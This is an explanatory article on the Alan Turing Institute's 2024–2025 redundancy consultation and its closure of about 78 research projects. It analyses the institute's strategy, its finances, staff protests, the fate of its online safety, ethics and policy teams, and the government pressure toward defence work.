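# Redundancies and project closures at the Alan Turing Institute, 2024–2025

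## Why the institute planned to run fewer projects (2015 to autumn 2024)

The Alan Turing Institute is the United Kingdom's national centre for research in data science and artificial intelligence (AI). It is a charity with headquarters in the British Library in London, and it had an average of 438 employees in the year to March 2024. In autumn 2024 it opened a consultation on redundancies and began a review of its research. According to its *Annual Report 2024-25*, the institute reviewed more than 100 projects and decided to close, spin out or complete 78 of them. Spinning out a project means moving it to another host, such as a university or a new organisation. The decisions affected research on online safety, ethics, public policy, housing and health inequality.

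The plan to run fewer projects dates back to the Alan Turing Institute's five-year strategy, *Turing 2.0* (2023), published in March 2023, about a year and a half before the consultation. The strategy was followed by a critical review on behalf of the institute's main funder, and then by a large deficit.

### How the institute came to have so many projects

In 2013 the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, recommended a national centre for data science. Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London) and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) founded the centre, named the Alan Turing Institute, in 2015. EPSRC funds academic research in engineering and the physical sciences and is now part of a larger public body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). The government provided £42 million over five years,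 according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge announced as one of five key partners*, and the universities were to contribute their own money. The institute's remit expanded to include AI in 2017, as a report to the government on the UK's AI industry had recommended.

The institute has its own scientists, software engineers and support staff, but much of its research happens at universities. By 2023 it was working with 38 universities and had a community of more than 500 researchers, all with university links. A quarter of its spending in 2023–24 went to partner institutions as grants.

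As a result, the institute's work was very varied. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* covers an AI weather model built with the Met Office, a land-use tool for planners in Newcastle, a study of weaknesses in national digital identity systems, a website where autistic people can record their sensory experiences, and workshops on AI with Scottish schoolchildren. Management had come to see this breadth as a fault. The report describes the institute's earlier focus as "more diffuse, sometimes siloed in independent programmes".

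### Turing 2.0 and its three areas

Under Turing 2.0 the institute would concentrate on three "grand challenges": health, environment and sustainability, and defence and national security. It chose them using three tests: whether the area presented a large societal or economic problem or opportunity, whether AI could transform it, and whether the UK could build a lasting advantage there. These tests are loose. Online safety would arguably pass the first two, and the institute could make a fair case that AI ethics passes the third, since by its own account it had produced the world's most-cited public-sector guidance on the subject.

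Each grand challenge would have "missions", which the strategy defines as having a clear target that only a set of coordinated objectives can reach. Missions are narrower than grand challenges, which are too broad to act on directly, and broader than single objectives, which are easy to act on but tend to stay isolated. One example was the autonomous defence of critical national cyber-infrastructure.

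Missions are hard to combine with a portfolio of over 100 projects, for two reasons. First, in a mission, someone sets a target and then commissions the work to reach it. In the older pattern, a researcher or partner had an idea and the institute found a place for it, so a project could be excellent and still contribute to no mission. Second, the institute had few staff for each project. In 2023–24 it had 117 staff in science and innovation and 205 supporting them, or about three people per project, not counting researchers on university payrolls. A sizeable mission could therefore grow only if other work shrank.

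In July 2024 the institute said, "We will do fewer things". But its strategy left unclear where social and policy research fitted. None of the three grand challenges covered that research, yet one of the strategy's three overall goals was to inform public debate and advise policymakers.

### What the quinquennial review asked for

UKRI reviews all the institutes it funds. In May 2023, two months after the strategy came out, an outside panel began the Alan Turing Institute's five-yearly review for EPSRC. The findings appeared in April 2024 as EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute*. Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired the panel. Its six other external members came from universities, the defence ministry's research laboratory, the Department for Transport and the quantum technology industry. The panel read the institute's documents and interviewed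 about 60 people, more than half of whom had a role there. UKRI's auditors examined the institute's governance and use of grants at the same time.

The panel saw "strong evidence" of high quality and impact in the research. Its examples included *The Turing Way*, an open handbook on reproducible and ethical data science, and Project Bluebird, which is developing AI for air traffic control. The panel also described the teams working on ethics and on research tools as "integral capabilities".

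Its concerns were about the organisation, and it grouped them under five heads:

- **Governance.** Every board member had a veto, which made decisions slow. The founding universities kept this power although they no longer paid towards core costs.
- **Implementation of the strategy.** The panel supported Turing 2.0 but could not tell how the institute would carry it out, or which existing activities would stop.
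- **Relationships with other organisations.** Some academics saw the institute as a competitor for grants and contracts.
- **Financial management.** The panel found it hard to work out how the institute had used its core funding, and it received no financial projections for the next five years.
- **Operational effectiveness.** There was no agreement on what the institute should do for government, business or universities.

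Several of these rest on the idea of "additionality". The panel thought that a national institute should take on problems that are difficult for any single university, and that its work should add to university research without duplicating it. Some interviewees said that one university could have run the institute's programmes, and others said the opposite. The panel found that some programmes met the standard but "not all" did, and it did not name the ones that fell short.

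The panel then set four conditions for further core funding. The institute had to produce:

1. a new governance structure, by the end of 2024;
2. a clearer account of what Turing 2.0 would involve and achieve;
3. an implementation plan with milestones and measures of success;
4. a five-year financial plan.

The last three were due in March 2024.

The panel came closest to calling for closures or job cuts in its third condition, which required the implementation plan to state "what existing activities will be discontinued/repurposed" and what new ones would begin. It also expected core money to go primarily to research aligned with the grand challenges, along with work that brings researchers together and unplanned opportunities. The panel therefore plainly assumed that some work would end or change, but it named no project, gave no number and did not ask for redundancies. On staffing, it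 wanted a plan for careers and recruitment, an account of how the institute was achieving efficiency, and enough stable funding to "recruit and retain high quality staff". It also asked the institute to continue its work on responsible innovation.

Jean Innes, who became chief executive in 2023, later wrote that the narrower focus was in line with EPSRC's conditions. This is accurate, but the institute had chosen to narrow its work before the panel first met, and it still decided for itself what to stop. UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the funder's public summary, presents sustained core funding as a key finding and does not mention closures.

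Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) noted that former prime minister Tony Blair and former foreign secretary William Hague had recently recommended winding down the institute's functions altogether. The institute had already dealt with the governance condition in February 2024, when its members agreed to new rules that gave independent trustees at least as many seats as trustees from the founding members, and gave the chair a casting vote. These rules probably also made it easier to end projects that a founding university might have wanted to keep.

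### More core funding, and a deficit

Core funding is the EPSRC grant that pays for running the institute, including management, rent, legal and personnel staff, computing, and some functions close to research. The panel wanted at least £15 million a year, which it said was the current level. That figure seems to combine two EPSRC awards for 2023–24, £10 million for core costs and £5 million for research on AI and the environment. The panel also criticised EPSRC for awarding the money one year at a time, which made it seriously risky for the institute to start longer programmes and so caused some of the fragmentation.

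The settlement was better than the minimum. In March 2024 the Chancellor promised £100 million over five years, and UKRI's *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced* tied it to the three grand challenges, while also mentioning fundamental research and work towards a "fair digital society". The grant began in April 2024:

| Financial year | Core grant |
|---|---|
| 2024–25 | £18m |
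| 2025–26 | £19m |
| 2026–27 | £20m |
| 2027–28 | £21m |
| 2028–29 | £22m |

A cut in core funding therefore cannot explain the redundancies. Total income, however, fell from £52.5 million in 2022–23 to about £45 million in 2023–24, mostly because research council income dropped by more than £10 million. Two large programmes had ended, one of them a five-year scheme worth nearly £40 million. Spending meanwhile rose from £47.3 million to £53 million, and staff costs increased by £6.5 million. Some of the growth in spending probably came from defence and security contracts, which ran at a surplus.

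The institute went from a surplus of £5.2 million to a deficit, which it first reported as £7.9 million. It later restated the deficit as £8.8 million because it had claimed about £0.8 million too much from EPSRC on one grant and had to repay it.

Most of this loss was deliberate, because the institute was spending money it had received in earlier years and set aside for particular purposes. Its ordinary operations lost only £0.6 million. The institute was not close to insolvency, but it could not sustain many more losses of this size. Its free reserves were £9 million on the restated figures, and the trustees had set a minimum of £8.2 million. The new grant of £18 million was £3 million more than EPSRC's two awards for the year before, an increase equal to about a third of the deficit.

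Closing a project with its own grant can still save core money, because the institute also contributes to jointly funded projects. It runs Project Bluebird with the air traffic company NATS and the University of Exeter. In 2023–24 the partnership had £2.1 million of its own income, and the institute moved another £540,000 into the project's fund from elsewhere in its accounts. A partnership with the bank HSBC had £390,000 of income and received £820,000 in transfers. These transfers include the institute's contributions to jointly funded projects but also other movements between funds, so they do not measure the subsidy exactly.

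Projects also share the costs of contracts, payroll, computing and office space, and a grant may not cover its project's full share. UKRI's auditors found that the institute had no method for calculating these charges and relied on a flat rate agreed with EPSRC. Without a proper costing, it is hard to know whether closing a project would free more core money than it would lose in grant income.

### Redundancy, "at risk" and collective consultation

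In UK law, a redundancy is a dismissal made because the employer is closing down or needs fewer people for a particular kind of work. Staff are "at risk of redundancy" once the employer has formally told them that they may lose their jobs. An employer that proposes 20 or more redundancies at one workplace within 90 days must first hold a collective consultation with a trade union or elected staff representatives about how to avoid or reduce the dismissals and soften their effects. In Great Britain in 2024, the consultation had to begin at least 30 days before the first dismissal took effect, or 45 days if the employer proposed 100 or more. The employer must try to reach agreement but does not have to succeed. Because plans can still change during the consultation, the number of people at risk is often well above the number who eventually lose their jobs.

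## The consultation and the review of projects (autumn 2024 to spring 2025)

The redundancy process began in October 2024 with a memo from management to "affected employees", which the Guardian reported on 17 October. Management counted 111 live projects and proposed to continue those that were "strategically aligned", meaning they fitted Turing 2.0, and to close the others or spin them out. Staff would elect representatives for the consultation, and management expected the process to end in February 2025.

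That timetable was much longer than the legal minimum, probably because the institute was consulting on job cuts while still deciding which projects to keep. An employer that recognises a trade union for the affected staff must consult the union rather than elected representatives. Because there were elections, the institute probably had no recognised union for these employees, which may be why staff made their public case through open letters.

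The Alan Turing Institute judged projects on their fit with its strategy, so a team could not save its project just by showing that the research was good or widely used. Jean Innes, the chief executive, later wrote in the institute's annual report for 2024–25 that stopping a project was "no reflection on the quality of the work". The focus on strategic fit was a particular problem for social and policy researchers, whose subjects lay outside the three grand challenges.

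The executive team ran the process. In June 2024 the trustees had approved a policy that left day-to-day decisions to the chief executive and her team, and the board's role was to support and question them. The team's membership was changing. Its chief operating officer had left in July, a chief technology officer started in October and left the following May, and a permanent finance director replaced an interim one during the consultation.

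### The figure of 140 jobs

Press coverage of the consultation often included the figure of 140 people out of 440. Staff had informally calculated that up to 140 colleagues might be affected. The figure was not a target set by management or a count of people who lost their jobs.

An official number probably existed, because UK law requires an employer to tell staff representatives in writing how many redundancies it proposes. That number would be a better measure of management's intentions than the staff estimate, which was almost a third of the workforce. The staff estimate still indicates how large the threat looked from inside.

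### Management's two reasons

The memo gave two reasons for the cuts. The institute had too many projects, and its core funding was lower than the strategy had assumed.

The first is consistent with what management had been saying since 2023. The second is harder to assess. Core funding had just gone up by £3 million and was due to keep rising, so the memo's claim can only be true if the institute had planned for even more funding.

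The institute published Turing 2.0 a year before it knew the size of the grant, and may well have assumed a different amount from the one it received. The assumed figure is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how big any gap was.

Management had also sounded much more optimistic about funding a few weeks earlier. In its 2023–24 annual report, published in September 2024, the Alan Turing Institute wrote that the settlement had "significantly mitigated" the risk to its long-term funding. In April 2025 Innes told the Financial Times that the changes were not about budget cuts, according to *Turing Institute axes quarter of projects* (2025), an account of the interview on the technology news site Fudzilla. She expected to add another £100 million of public and private money to the £100 million grant. The strategy may always have depended on that second sum, but she did not say so.

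The institute's general fund receives the core grant and pays for operations. According to the accounts, it took in £20.9 million and spent £16.1 million in 2024–25, the year of the consultation, leaving a surplus of £4.8 million. The institute then moved £5 million out of the fund to set up its new research programmes.

The institute made an overall deficit of £9.2 million, which it attributed to starting new projects while still reviewing the old ones. The losses were in research. The institute spent £9.2 million from funds that the trustees had set aside for particular purposes, and these funds received almost no new income. One of them, which supported research projects and matched outside money, fell from £5.5 million to £0.6 million during the year. Spending on projects paid for by outside partners exceeded the income from them by £5.1 million.

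The institute was under real financial pressure. Its core grant comfortably covered its running costs but could not also replace the savings that had been paying for research, at least while the institute was trying to launch new missions. "Less core funding" is therefore a poor description of the problem. Management could have kept more of the old projects by starting fewer new ones, so the cuts reflected a choice about priorities as much as a shortage of money.

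### The staff letters

Relations between staff and management were already poor before the memo. The institute had recruited four directors of science and innovation, all men, to lead the work under Turing 2.0. In March 2024 more than 180 staff signed a letter criticising the appointments and questioning whether the institute took inclusion seriously, according to the business news site BusinessCloud. The signatories made up about two-fifths of the workforce.

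In the second letter, sent during the consultation, 93 employees told the board that they had no confidence in the executive leadership and asked the trustees to intervene. The Guardian reported on the letter on 11 December 2024. The employees argued that the redundancies threatened the institute's credibility, would lose it grants and could stop it from meeting existing contracts. They also objected to a lack of transparency and accountability, and described rising stress and burnout. Politico reported that an internal review had reached similar conclusions.

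The signatories made up about a fifth of the staff, and it is hard to know what the rest thought. People whose jobs were at risk had an interest in opposing the cuts, but also had good reason not to sign a letter against the managers who would decide who stayed.

The warning about grants and contracts was the most concrete part of the letter and the easiest to check. A research grant usually pays for specific work by people with specific skills. If they leave, the institute has to find replacements, move the grant to another host or give up the remaining money. Even before anyone loses a job, uncertainty can lead researchers to look elsewhere and make partners hesitate to sign new agreements. Management knew about this danger, since the institute's annual report for 2023–24 had listed the loss of talent during the transition among its main risks.

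The later accounts partly support the signatories. Income from research partnerships fell from £11.4 million in 2023–24 to £9.5 million in 2024–25, although some of the drop was probably due to grants ending as scheduled. The institute also forecast that lower grant income would cancel out its savings in the short term. In effect, it agreed with the staff that grant income would fall, but treated the loss as a temporary result of its change of direction. This does not prove that the consultation drove away any particular funder.

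Two of the four science directors hired to lead the new strategy had left by the time of the December letter. A year later the institute listed only one science director, Tim Watson in defence and national security, and "mission directors" led the other areas.

Innes told the Financial Times, "It is a significant transformation and these processes are really unsettling," but defended the move to a small number of problems with practical impact. The institute says it supported staff with regular communication, surveys and referrals to support services. According to BusinessCloud, staff called the project closures abrupt and poorly communicated. Both accounts could be accurate, because staff had known since 2023 that the institute wanted fewer projects but could not know which ones would close until the review reached them.

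The board did not do what the signatories wanted. It later listed "continued support for, and constructive challenge of" the executive team among its principal decisions of the year.

### From 111 projects to 78 decisions

Three different project counts have appeared in public. The memo gave 111 live projects. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the institute would shut or offload almost a quarter of its 101 current initiatives, and Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change* reproduced the passage. The annual report for 2024–25, which the trustees approved in December 2025, gave 78 out of "over 100".

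A reader who saw only the last two could conclude that the cuts had tripled between April and December. They had not. The breakdown that Fudzilla took from the Financial Times interview explains most of the difference:

| Outcome as of April 2025 | Projects |
|---|---|
| Closed | 21 |
| Wrapped up | 49 |
| Moved elsewhere | 4 |
| Undecided | 5 |
| Kept, in some cases with changes | 22 |
| **Total** | **101** |

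The "almost a quarter" is 25 of the 101 projects, made up of 21 closures and four transfers. Adding the 49 that the institute was wrapping up gives 74, four short of the later figure of 78. The simplest explanation is that the institute eventually dropped four of the five undecided projects. That is a guess, but the timing fits, because Computer Weekly was already using the figure of 78 when it covered Innes's decision to step down in September 2025.

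The reason for the drop from 111 to 101 is less clear. Ten projects may have finished during the winter, or the institute may have merged some or counted them differently.

The 49 wrapped-up projects matter most for judging the scale of the cuts, but are also the most ambiguous. Research projects normally have an end date, so some of the 49 were probably due to finish anyway, and the institute could call them "completed" without having cut anything. The accounts give some support for this: the institute owed grant recipients £3.6 million less at the end of the year, mainly because some grant-funded projects had concluded. Other projects may have finished early or lost a renewal they could have expected. In its annual report, the institute did not break down the 78 projects and described them all as not aligned with its new direction.

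The April figures support a count of 21 outright closures plus an unknown share of the 49, so it would be wrong to say that the institute cancelled 78 projects. Counting only the 21 would also be misleading, because a programme that usually replaces finished projects with similar ones shrinks when the replacements stop. By April the institute had committed to keeping only 22 of its 101 projects.

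The memo listed spinning out as one of two options for projects that did not fit, but by April only four projects were moving to another host. A spin-out needs an organisation willing to take the project on, and usually a funder's consent, so the institute could not decide on one alone.

In August 2025 a spokesperson told the technology news site The Stack that the institute was still closing, completing or spinning out "a significant number" of projects and would reinvest in its new priorities.

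### Redundancies by March 2025

By the end of March 2025, the institute had made far fewer than 140 people redundant. In its accounts, it set aside £166,049 for restructuring, to cover staff who had received notice of compulsory redundancy by 31 March 2025. About £131,000 was for termination payments and £10,000 for social security costs. The remaining £25,000 or so appears to be the institute's estimate for legal advice.

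Over the following two days, the Financial Times wrote that the institute was "considering job cuts" (1 April), and Fudzilla added that layoffs were not final. Some employees already had notice by then, though the wider plan may still have been undecided.

The accounts do not give the number of people covered by the £131,000 provision. The institute also made termination payments to 13 people during the year, worth £160,437 in total, or about £12,300 each. At that average, the provision would cover ten or eleven more people. The real number could easily be higher, since redundancy pay depends on length of service and recent recruits may receive very little, but the provision is unlikely to cover anything close to 140 people.

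The 13 payments are not a count of redundancies either, because the accounts do not separate voluntary from compulsory departures. The institute had made nine such payments the year before, worth only £34,294 in total, so the increase is probably related to the restructuring. But the accounts also leave out anyone who resigned without a payment, perhaps expecting their project to close. The number of people who left because of the consultation is therefore unknown, and may be well above the number the institute dismissed.

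Average headcount fell only from 438 to 433, but an average taken over the whole year would hardly change if someone left in March.

The institute had set aside £1 million in 2023–24 for the organisational changes that Turing 2.0 required, including restructuring. It added £500,000 in 2024–25 and spent about £800,000 from the fund that year. Its legal fees rose from £183,000 to £658,000 over the same period, though the accounts do not show how much of the increase came from the redundancies.

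After reviewing its research, the institute began a similar review of its operational teams. This led to a further round of job cuts in 2025, which put about 50 people at risk of redundancy.

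## Which research stopped and which continued (2025)

By August 2025 the institute had told around 50 staff that they were at risk of redundancy. It was also closing research on online safety, housing and health inequality, according to *Alan Turing Institute faces toxic culture accusations* (Faragher, 2025) in the trade magazine Personnel Today. BusinessCloud also listed AI ethics among the subjects that lost projects. The institute's annual report does not list the 78 projects, so the evidence on individual teams comes mostly from press coverage, staff profiles and announcements by new employers.

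Most of the affected work belonged to the Public Policy Programme, which Helen Margetts, a political scientist at Oxford, founded in 2018 and ran with Cosmina Dorobantu. The programme included much of the institute's research on ethics, a group that modelled housing markets, and the Online Safety Team.

### The 50 staff at risk

Faragher linked the redundancy notices to the closure of projects, which suggests that at least some of the 50 were researchers. Alex Chalmers, an editor at the magazine Works in Progress, also linked them in an opinion article for UnHerd (2025).

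The timing suggests that operational staff were also at risk, because the institute was by then restructuring its support teams. In September its chair, Douglas Gurr, expected the restructure to finish that autumn, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025). Support staff also outnumbered scientific staff. The 50 people, about one in nine employees, probably came from both groups, but neither Faragher nor Chalmers gives a breakdown by job.

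### Online safety

The Online Safety Team studied online hate, harassment, extremism and misinformation. The Alan Turing Institute described the team's work in a document for Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Part of the team built and tested machine-learning tools that flag toxic posts and rate their severity. Another part ran the Online Harms Observatory, which mapped how common harmful content was and what effect it had.

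One of the programme's last large studies in this area was *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a survey of 1,403 UK adults about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. More than nine in ten respondents worried that deepfakes could add to child sexual abuse material, increase distrust in information and manipulate public opinion. Only 8% had used a tool to make deepfakes. Most doubted that they could recognise a deepfake, but most still trusted the audio and video they came across online. The researchers concluded that the UK needed media literacy programmes, among other measures.

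The Public Policy Programme also influenced the Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on harmful online content, according to the London School of Economics (LSE), which later hired both of the programme's directors. LSE has reason to praise its recruits, but the claim is plausible because the institute worked directly with Ofcom, which enforces the Act. In 2022, the institute and Ofcom found that seven in ten Premier League footballers had received abuse on Twitter.

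Faragher's report is the clearest evidence that this research stopped. It is unclear whether anyone took over the Observatory or where most of the team went.

### Ethics and responsible innovation

David Leslie, the institute's director of ethics and responsible innovation research, wrote *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), which became the government's official guidance on designing and using AI responsibly in the public sector. The Alan Turing Institute (2023) listed this guidance first among its achievements in the foreword to Turing 2.0. The institute also worked with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, on guidance about how organisations should explain decisions they make with AI.

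Its researchers then developed a method for assessing the risks that an AI system poses to human rights. On 5 December 2024, during the redundancy consultation, the Alan Turing Institute announced that the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, had adopted the method. International adoption did not protect the programme from closure, but the programme's record makes it easy to believe Innes's statement that closing a project was "no reflection on the quality of the work".

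The ethics team probably shrank but did not disappear. Professor David Leslie's profiles on the websites of Queen Mary University of London and SXSW London, a festival first held in June 2025, still list his post at the institute alongside his university chair. Neither profile is dated, so they are weak evidence that he stayed after the cuts. In 2026 the institute's homepage still featured research on children's rights in AI. The institute had £0.6 million set aside for safe and ethical AI at the end of March 2025, down from £0.8 million a year earlier. It is unclear which ethics projects ended and how many researchers left with them.

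### Housing and health inequality

The housing research belonged to a group led by the economist Omar Guerrero. The group worked in computational social science, which uses computer models and large datasets to study how societies work. In an advertisement for a researcher, Guerrero listed housing markets among the group's topics, along with labour, technological change, production networks and AI for development.

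Guerrero wanted to analyse housing policies with "explainable" AI, meaning models whose workings people can inspect. He told Lee, in an interview for *Could AI help assess housing need and deliver more social homes*, that such models could help policymakers fine-tune their plans for social housing and "avoid bad policy design". Officials who have to defend a policy need to know why a model predicts that it will work. It is less clear whether a housing tool was ever finished. In 2020 the institute had produced a tool in a related area, with backing from the United Nations Development Programme, to help governments choose their development priorities.

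Guerrero now teaches at the University of Helsinki, where he still works on housing markets. In his staff profile, *Omar A. Guerrero*, he says he moved because he wanted to teach and does not mention the cuts, so his departure may have had nothing to do with them. Some of the modelling may also have continued in London. The institute's 2026 homepage featured another researcher, Zachary Kessler, who was helping to model labour and housing markets, although Kessler's profile could be older than the closures.

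Least is known about the research on health inequality. Faragher names it as a subject of closing research but identifies no team or project. The health programme section of the institute's annual report covers models of the heart and a partnership with the drug company Roche on why patients respond differently to treatment. The heart researchers study differences by age, sex and obesity, but they are looking for changes in the heart's electrical properties, not the effects of income, housing or government policy on health. It is unclear what the health inequality researchers had produced or where they went.

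### Public policy

According to LSE (2025), the Public Policy Programme had over 55 researchers working full-time, and its partners included more than 100 public bodies, such as government departments, regulators, local councils and the World Bank. The institute had 117 scientific staff of its own in 2023–24. If most of the programme's researchers were on its payroll at that time, they made up nearly half of its scientific staff.

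Much of the programme's research was practical. In March 2024, it estimated that AI could help automate around 84% of repetitive transactions across 200 government services. It also ran the AI Standards Hub, which helps organisations follow and take part in the writing of technical standards for AI.

During 2024–25 the trustees received an independent external review of Digital Society and Policy, the institute's label for its social and policy research. In its annual report, the institute mentions the review only as an example of the outside advice that helped the board make decisions, and does not give the reviewer's name, findings or recommendations, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewer recommended a smaller programme or management had already decided on one.

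In May 2025 the Liberal Democrat peer Timothy Clement-Jones asked in the House of Lords whether the institute would keep a leading role in advising on AI ethics, regulation and standards. The science minister, Patrick Vallance, replied by listing health, the environment, defence and security, and fundamental AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Science and Innovation* (2025), a copy of the official record. Nicola Blackwood, a former trustee of the institute, then suggested that it could prepare public servants and regulators for AI. The Public Policy Programme was already doing this, but Vallance did not name it. He mentioned the AI Standards Hub and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, which is part of the institute's defence programme. He also gave a weather model as an example of work that could help the public sector adopt AI.

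In July, Margetts and Dorobantu quit, the BBC reported in *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse*. On 3 September, a member of the Lords asked the government for its view of the "potential closure" of the programme, given their departures, and how a closure would affect the institute's charitable mission.

Vallance replied on 19 September, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). He said that the institute was independent, was consulting on how to concentrate on fewer projects and was handling the matter internally. He did not confirm or deny that the programme was closing, and he did not assess the effect on the charity. But in another written answer the day before, also on Parallel Parliament, he had backed the general direction for the government, saying that the institute needed to take "further steps" away from a broad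 portfolio.

The institute's legal purpose as a charity is to further education in the data sciences for the public benefit, particularly through research, knowledge exchange and public engagement. That wording does not mention policy or ethics, so the trustees could probably end the programme without breaching that purpose.

Some staff believed that political interest had influenced the decision. After Innes announced her resignation in September, the institute's leaders allegedly told a staff meeting that digital society and policy did not interest ministers, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). In its statement to the magazine, the institute promised further work on defence, environment and health but did not mention social policy.

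By December 2025 the institute was describing Digital Society and Policy as a "developing" function that would work "flexibly in response to demand" and bring in outside experts. Unlike the old programme, whose standing team could spend years on a subject and publish findings nobody had asked for, the new function would start work when a government department or another client had a question. It could still produce guidance when a regulator asked for it, but it is less suited to projects like the Online Harms Observatory, which is useful because it measures the same problem over time. The institute's description gave no staff numbers or budget, but the function is likely to be much smaller than the programme it replaced because outside experts would do more of the work.

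Several of the programme's senior people have moved to LSE. Dorobantu joined the university's Data Science Institute in September 2025, and Margetts worked with it as an adviser and visiting professor. In March 2026 LSE (2026) announced that it had also hired Florian Ostmann, who had led the Alan Turing Institute's work on the AI Standards Hub, and Chris Thomas, who had led a project on whether regulators were ready for AI. Three months later LSE (2026) appointed Margetts to run the Data Science Institute and turn it into the Global Institute for Technology and Society, with Dorobantu as co-director.

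LSE announced four appointments and did not mention any transfer of projects or grants, so this was not a spin-out in the institute's sense. The AI Standards Hub still appeared on the Turing's website in 2026, but it is unclear who ran it after Ostmann left.

### What the institute kept

In its annual report for 2024–25, the institute described the following surviving or new work:

- **Defence and national security.** The institute kept its centres for defence AI, cyber defence, and emerging technology and security. It also started a mission to protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and water stations from cyber-attacks. One of the mission's tools tricks malicious software into revealing itself inside a simulated industrial system.
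- **Environmental Forecasting.** This mission covers AI models for weather and sea ice, including FastNet, which the institute is developing with the Met Office.
- **Sustainability.** Researchers use AI to help cut carbon emissions from transport, manufacturing and infrastructure.
- **Cardiac Digital Twins.** The team builds computer replicas of patients' hearts to improve treatment. It has tested an automated method on data from over 55,000 people.
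- **AI for Physical Systems.** This mission develops faster ways to simulate physical processes, and the institute classes it as fundamental research.

Project Bluebird, the air traffic control partnership, also continued.

The environment and health missions were less secure than the defence work. At the September staff meeting, leaders reportedly said these missions might continue with money from outside government, but later said the institute had to focus on the government's priorities. In October, a parliamentarian asked how the government would protect research outside defence. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister Baroness Lloyd replied that health and environment were still grand challenges, but she did not promise any funding for them.

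### The argument over dropping ethics and policy research

In August 2025, a spokesperson told The Stack that the institute was narrowing its work because it should do what industry or individual universities could not or would not do. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had used almost the same words in a July letter to the institute, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. The EPSRC panel had set a similar standard in its 2024 review.

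This test gives a mixed result for social and policy research. Technology companies could study online harms with far more data than the institute had, but they have a commercial reason not to publish findings that make their products look bad. Universities are a better alternative. Margetts had directed a research institute on the internet and society at Oxford before she founded the Turing programme, and LSE is now building another with her. If universities can run such institutes, a national body has less reason to run one.

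The same objection also applies to some of the work that survived. With the institute's support, University of Cambridge researchers developed Aardvark, one of the weather models the institute promotes. The heart researchers work with King's College London and Imperial College London. The institute can reply that these missions bring together several universities, public agencies and sensitive data, which one university would find difficult. But much the same argument could be made for the Public Policy Programme, which had 100 public partners. The three grand challenges are a much better explanation of what the institute kept than this test is.

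Chalmers was harsher in UnHerd, arguing that the institute had been slow to see the importance of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and "often seemed to get lost in highly politicized ethics debates". He thought people working in AI had more respect for the institute's defence team, which recruited from outside universities and worked directly with the security services.

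Chalmers did not name any ethics project that had gone wrong, and the best-known outputs do not fit his description well. Guidance for civil servants and a method for assessing risks to human rights involve political values, but they are also practical tools that public bodies asked for or adopted. The EPSRC panel, most of whose members had no obvious stake in the ethics team, had called the team's work an "integral" capability. His criticism about language models is more serious, but it applies to the institute's technical research. Closing a survey team makes an institute better at building models only if the money goes to people who can build them.

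Some critics said the cuts narrowed the institute's work too much. A member of staff told Times Higher Education that a single focus was "too narrow", because AI is valuable in so many fields. Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, warned that the institute would shut out many researchers and might no longer seem like a national institute. However, the institute had tried a broad approach for most of a decade, and the EPSRC panel found the results fragmented. It also had too few staff per project to cover every use of AI well.

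The second argument, about independence, is stronger. Clement-Jones said that the country needed a body to give "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use of AI, and he wanted the institute to do this. AI companies have products to sell, and a government department may be judging its own policies. A publicly funded institute with its own trustees is better placed to give both of them unwelcome advice. A demand-led function is a poor substitute, because the people asking the questions may be the ones who most need criticism.

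The institute's independence was also limited, because it depended heavily on public money. If its leaders did tell staff that ministers had no interest in social research, they were treating that lack of interest as a reason to do less of it. A university department may be freer to criticise the government, but it lacks the standing of a national institute and, at least at first, the network of public bodies that the Turing programme had spent seven years building. LSE has hired people who know that network well, but it had announced only four appointments by June 2026, compared with the 55 researchers the programme once had.

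## What the cuts did to the institute's capacity (July 2025 to November 2026)

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the institute asking it to focus on defence, national security and "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that the UK controls. He wrote that defence and security projects "should form a core" of its activities, according to the technology news site UKTN (*Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up, says think tank*, 2025). He also wanted closer relationships with the armed forces and the intelligence agencies.

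### Did the letter cause the closures?

Some coverage blamed the letter for the closures. In August, The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov’s defence, security and sovereignty AI* presented them as a result of the institute aligning itself with the government.

The letter can explain only about four of the 78 projects, unless the institute later reopened decisions it had made by April 2025. It announced its review in October 2024, nine months before the letter, and by April 2025 it had closed, wrapped up or moved 74 projects, with five undecided. The Stack itself noted that the overhaul had already begun.

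In its annual report, the Alan Turing Institute also dates the decisions to 2024–25 and attributes them to its own strategy and EPSRC's conditions. This is weak evidence by itself, because the trustees approved the report five months after Kyle's letter and had reason to present the cuts as their own idea. The April figures are better evidence, because Innes gave them to the Financial Times before the letter. Ministers may have privately said what they wanted before then, but the October memo gave other reasons, and there is no sign that ministers chose which projects to stop.

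The letter could still affect a lot because in July 2025 the institute had not finished restructuring its operational teams. It also had not decided how to spend any savings, how large a social policy function to keep, or how much weight to give each of its three grand challenges, which Turing 2.0 had treated as equals.

On 15 August Innes and the chair, Douglas Gurr, agreed to "step up" work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025). Employees had alleged that Kyle threatened to withdraw the institute's funding if it did not focus more on defence. He had little need to threaten this explicitly, because the core grant provided more than a third of the institute's income in 2024–25 and was already due for review halfway through its five years.

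In October 2025, the institute announced a new programme that included a mission to protect critical infrastructure from cyber-attacks (Think Digital Partners, *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities*, 2025). The board also commissioned advice on defence from Blythe Crawford, a former RAF air commodore who had recently commanded the UK's Air and Space Warfare Centre. The weather research now also aimed to build "sovereign capability".

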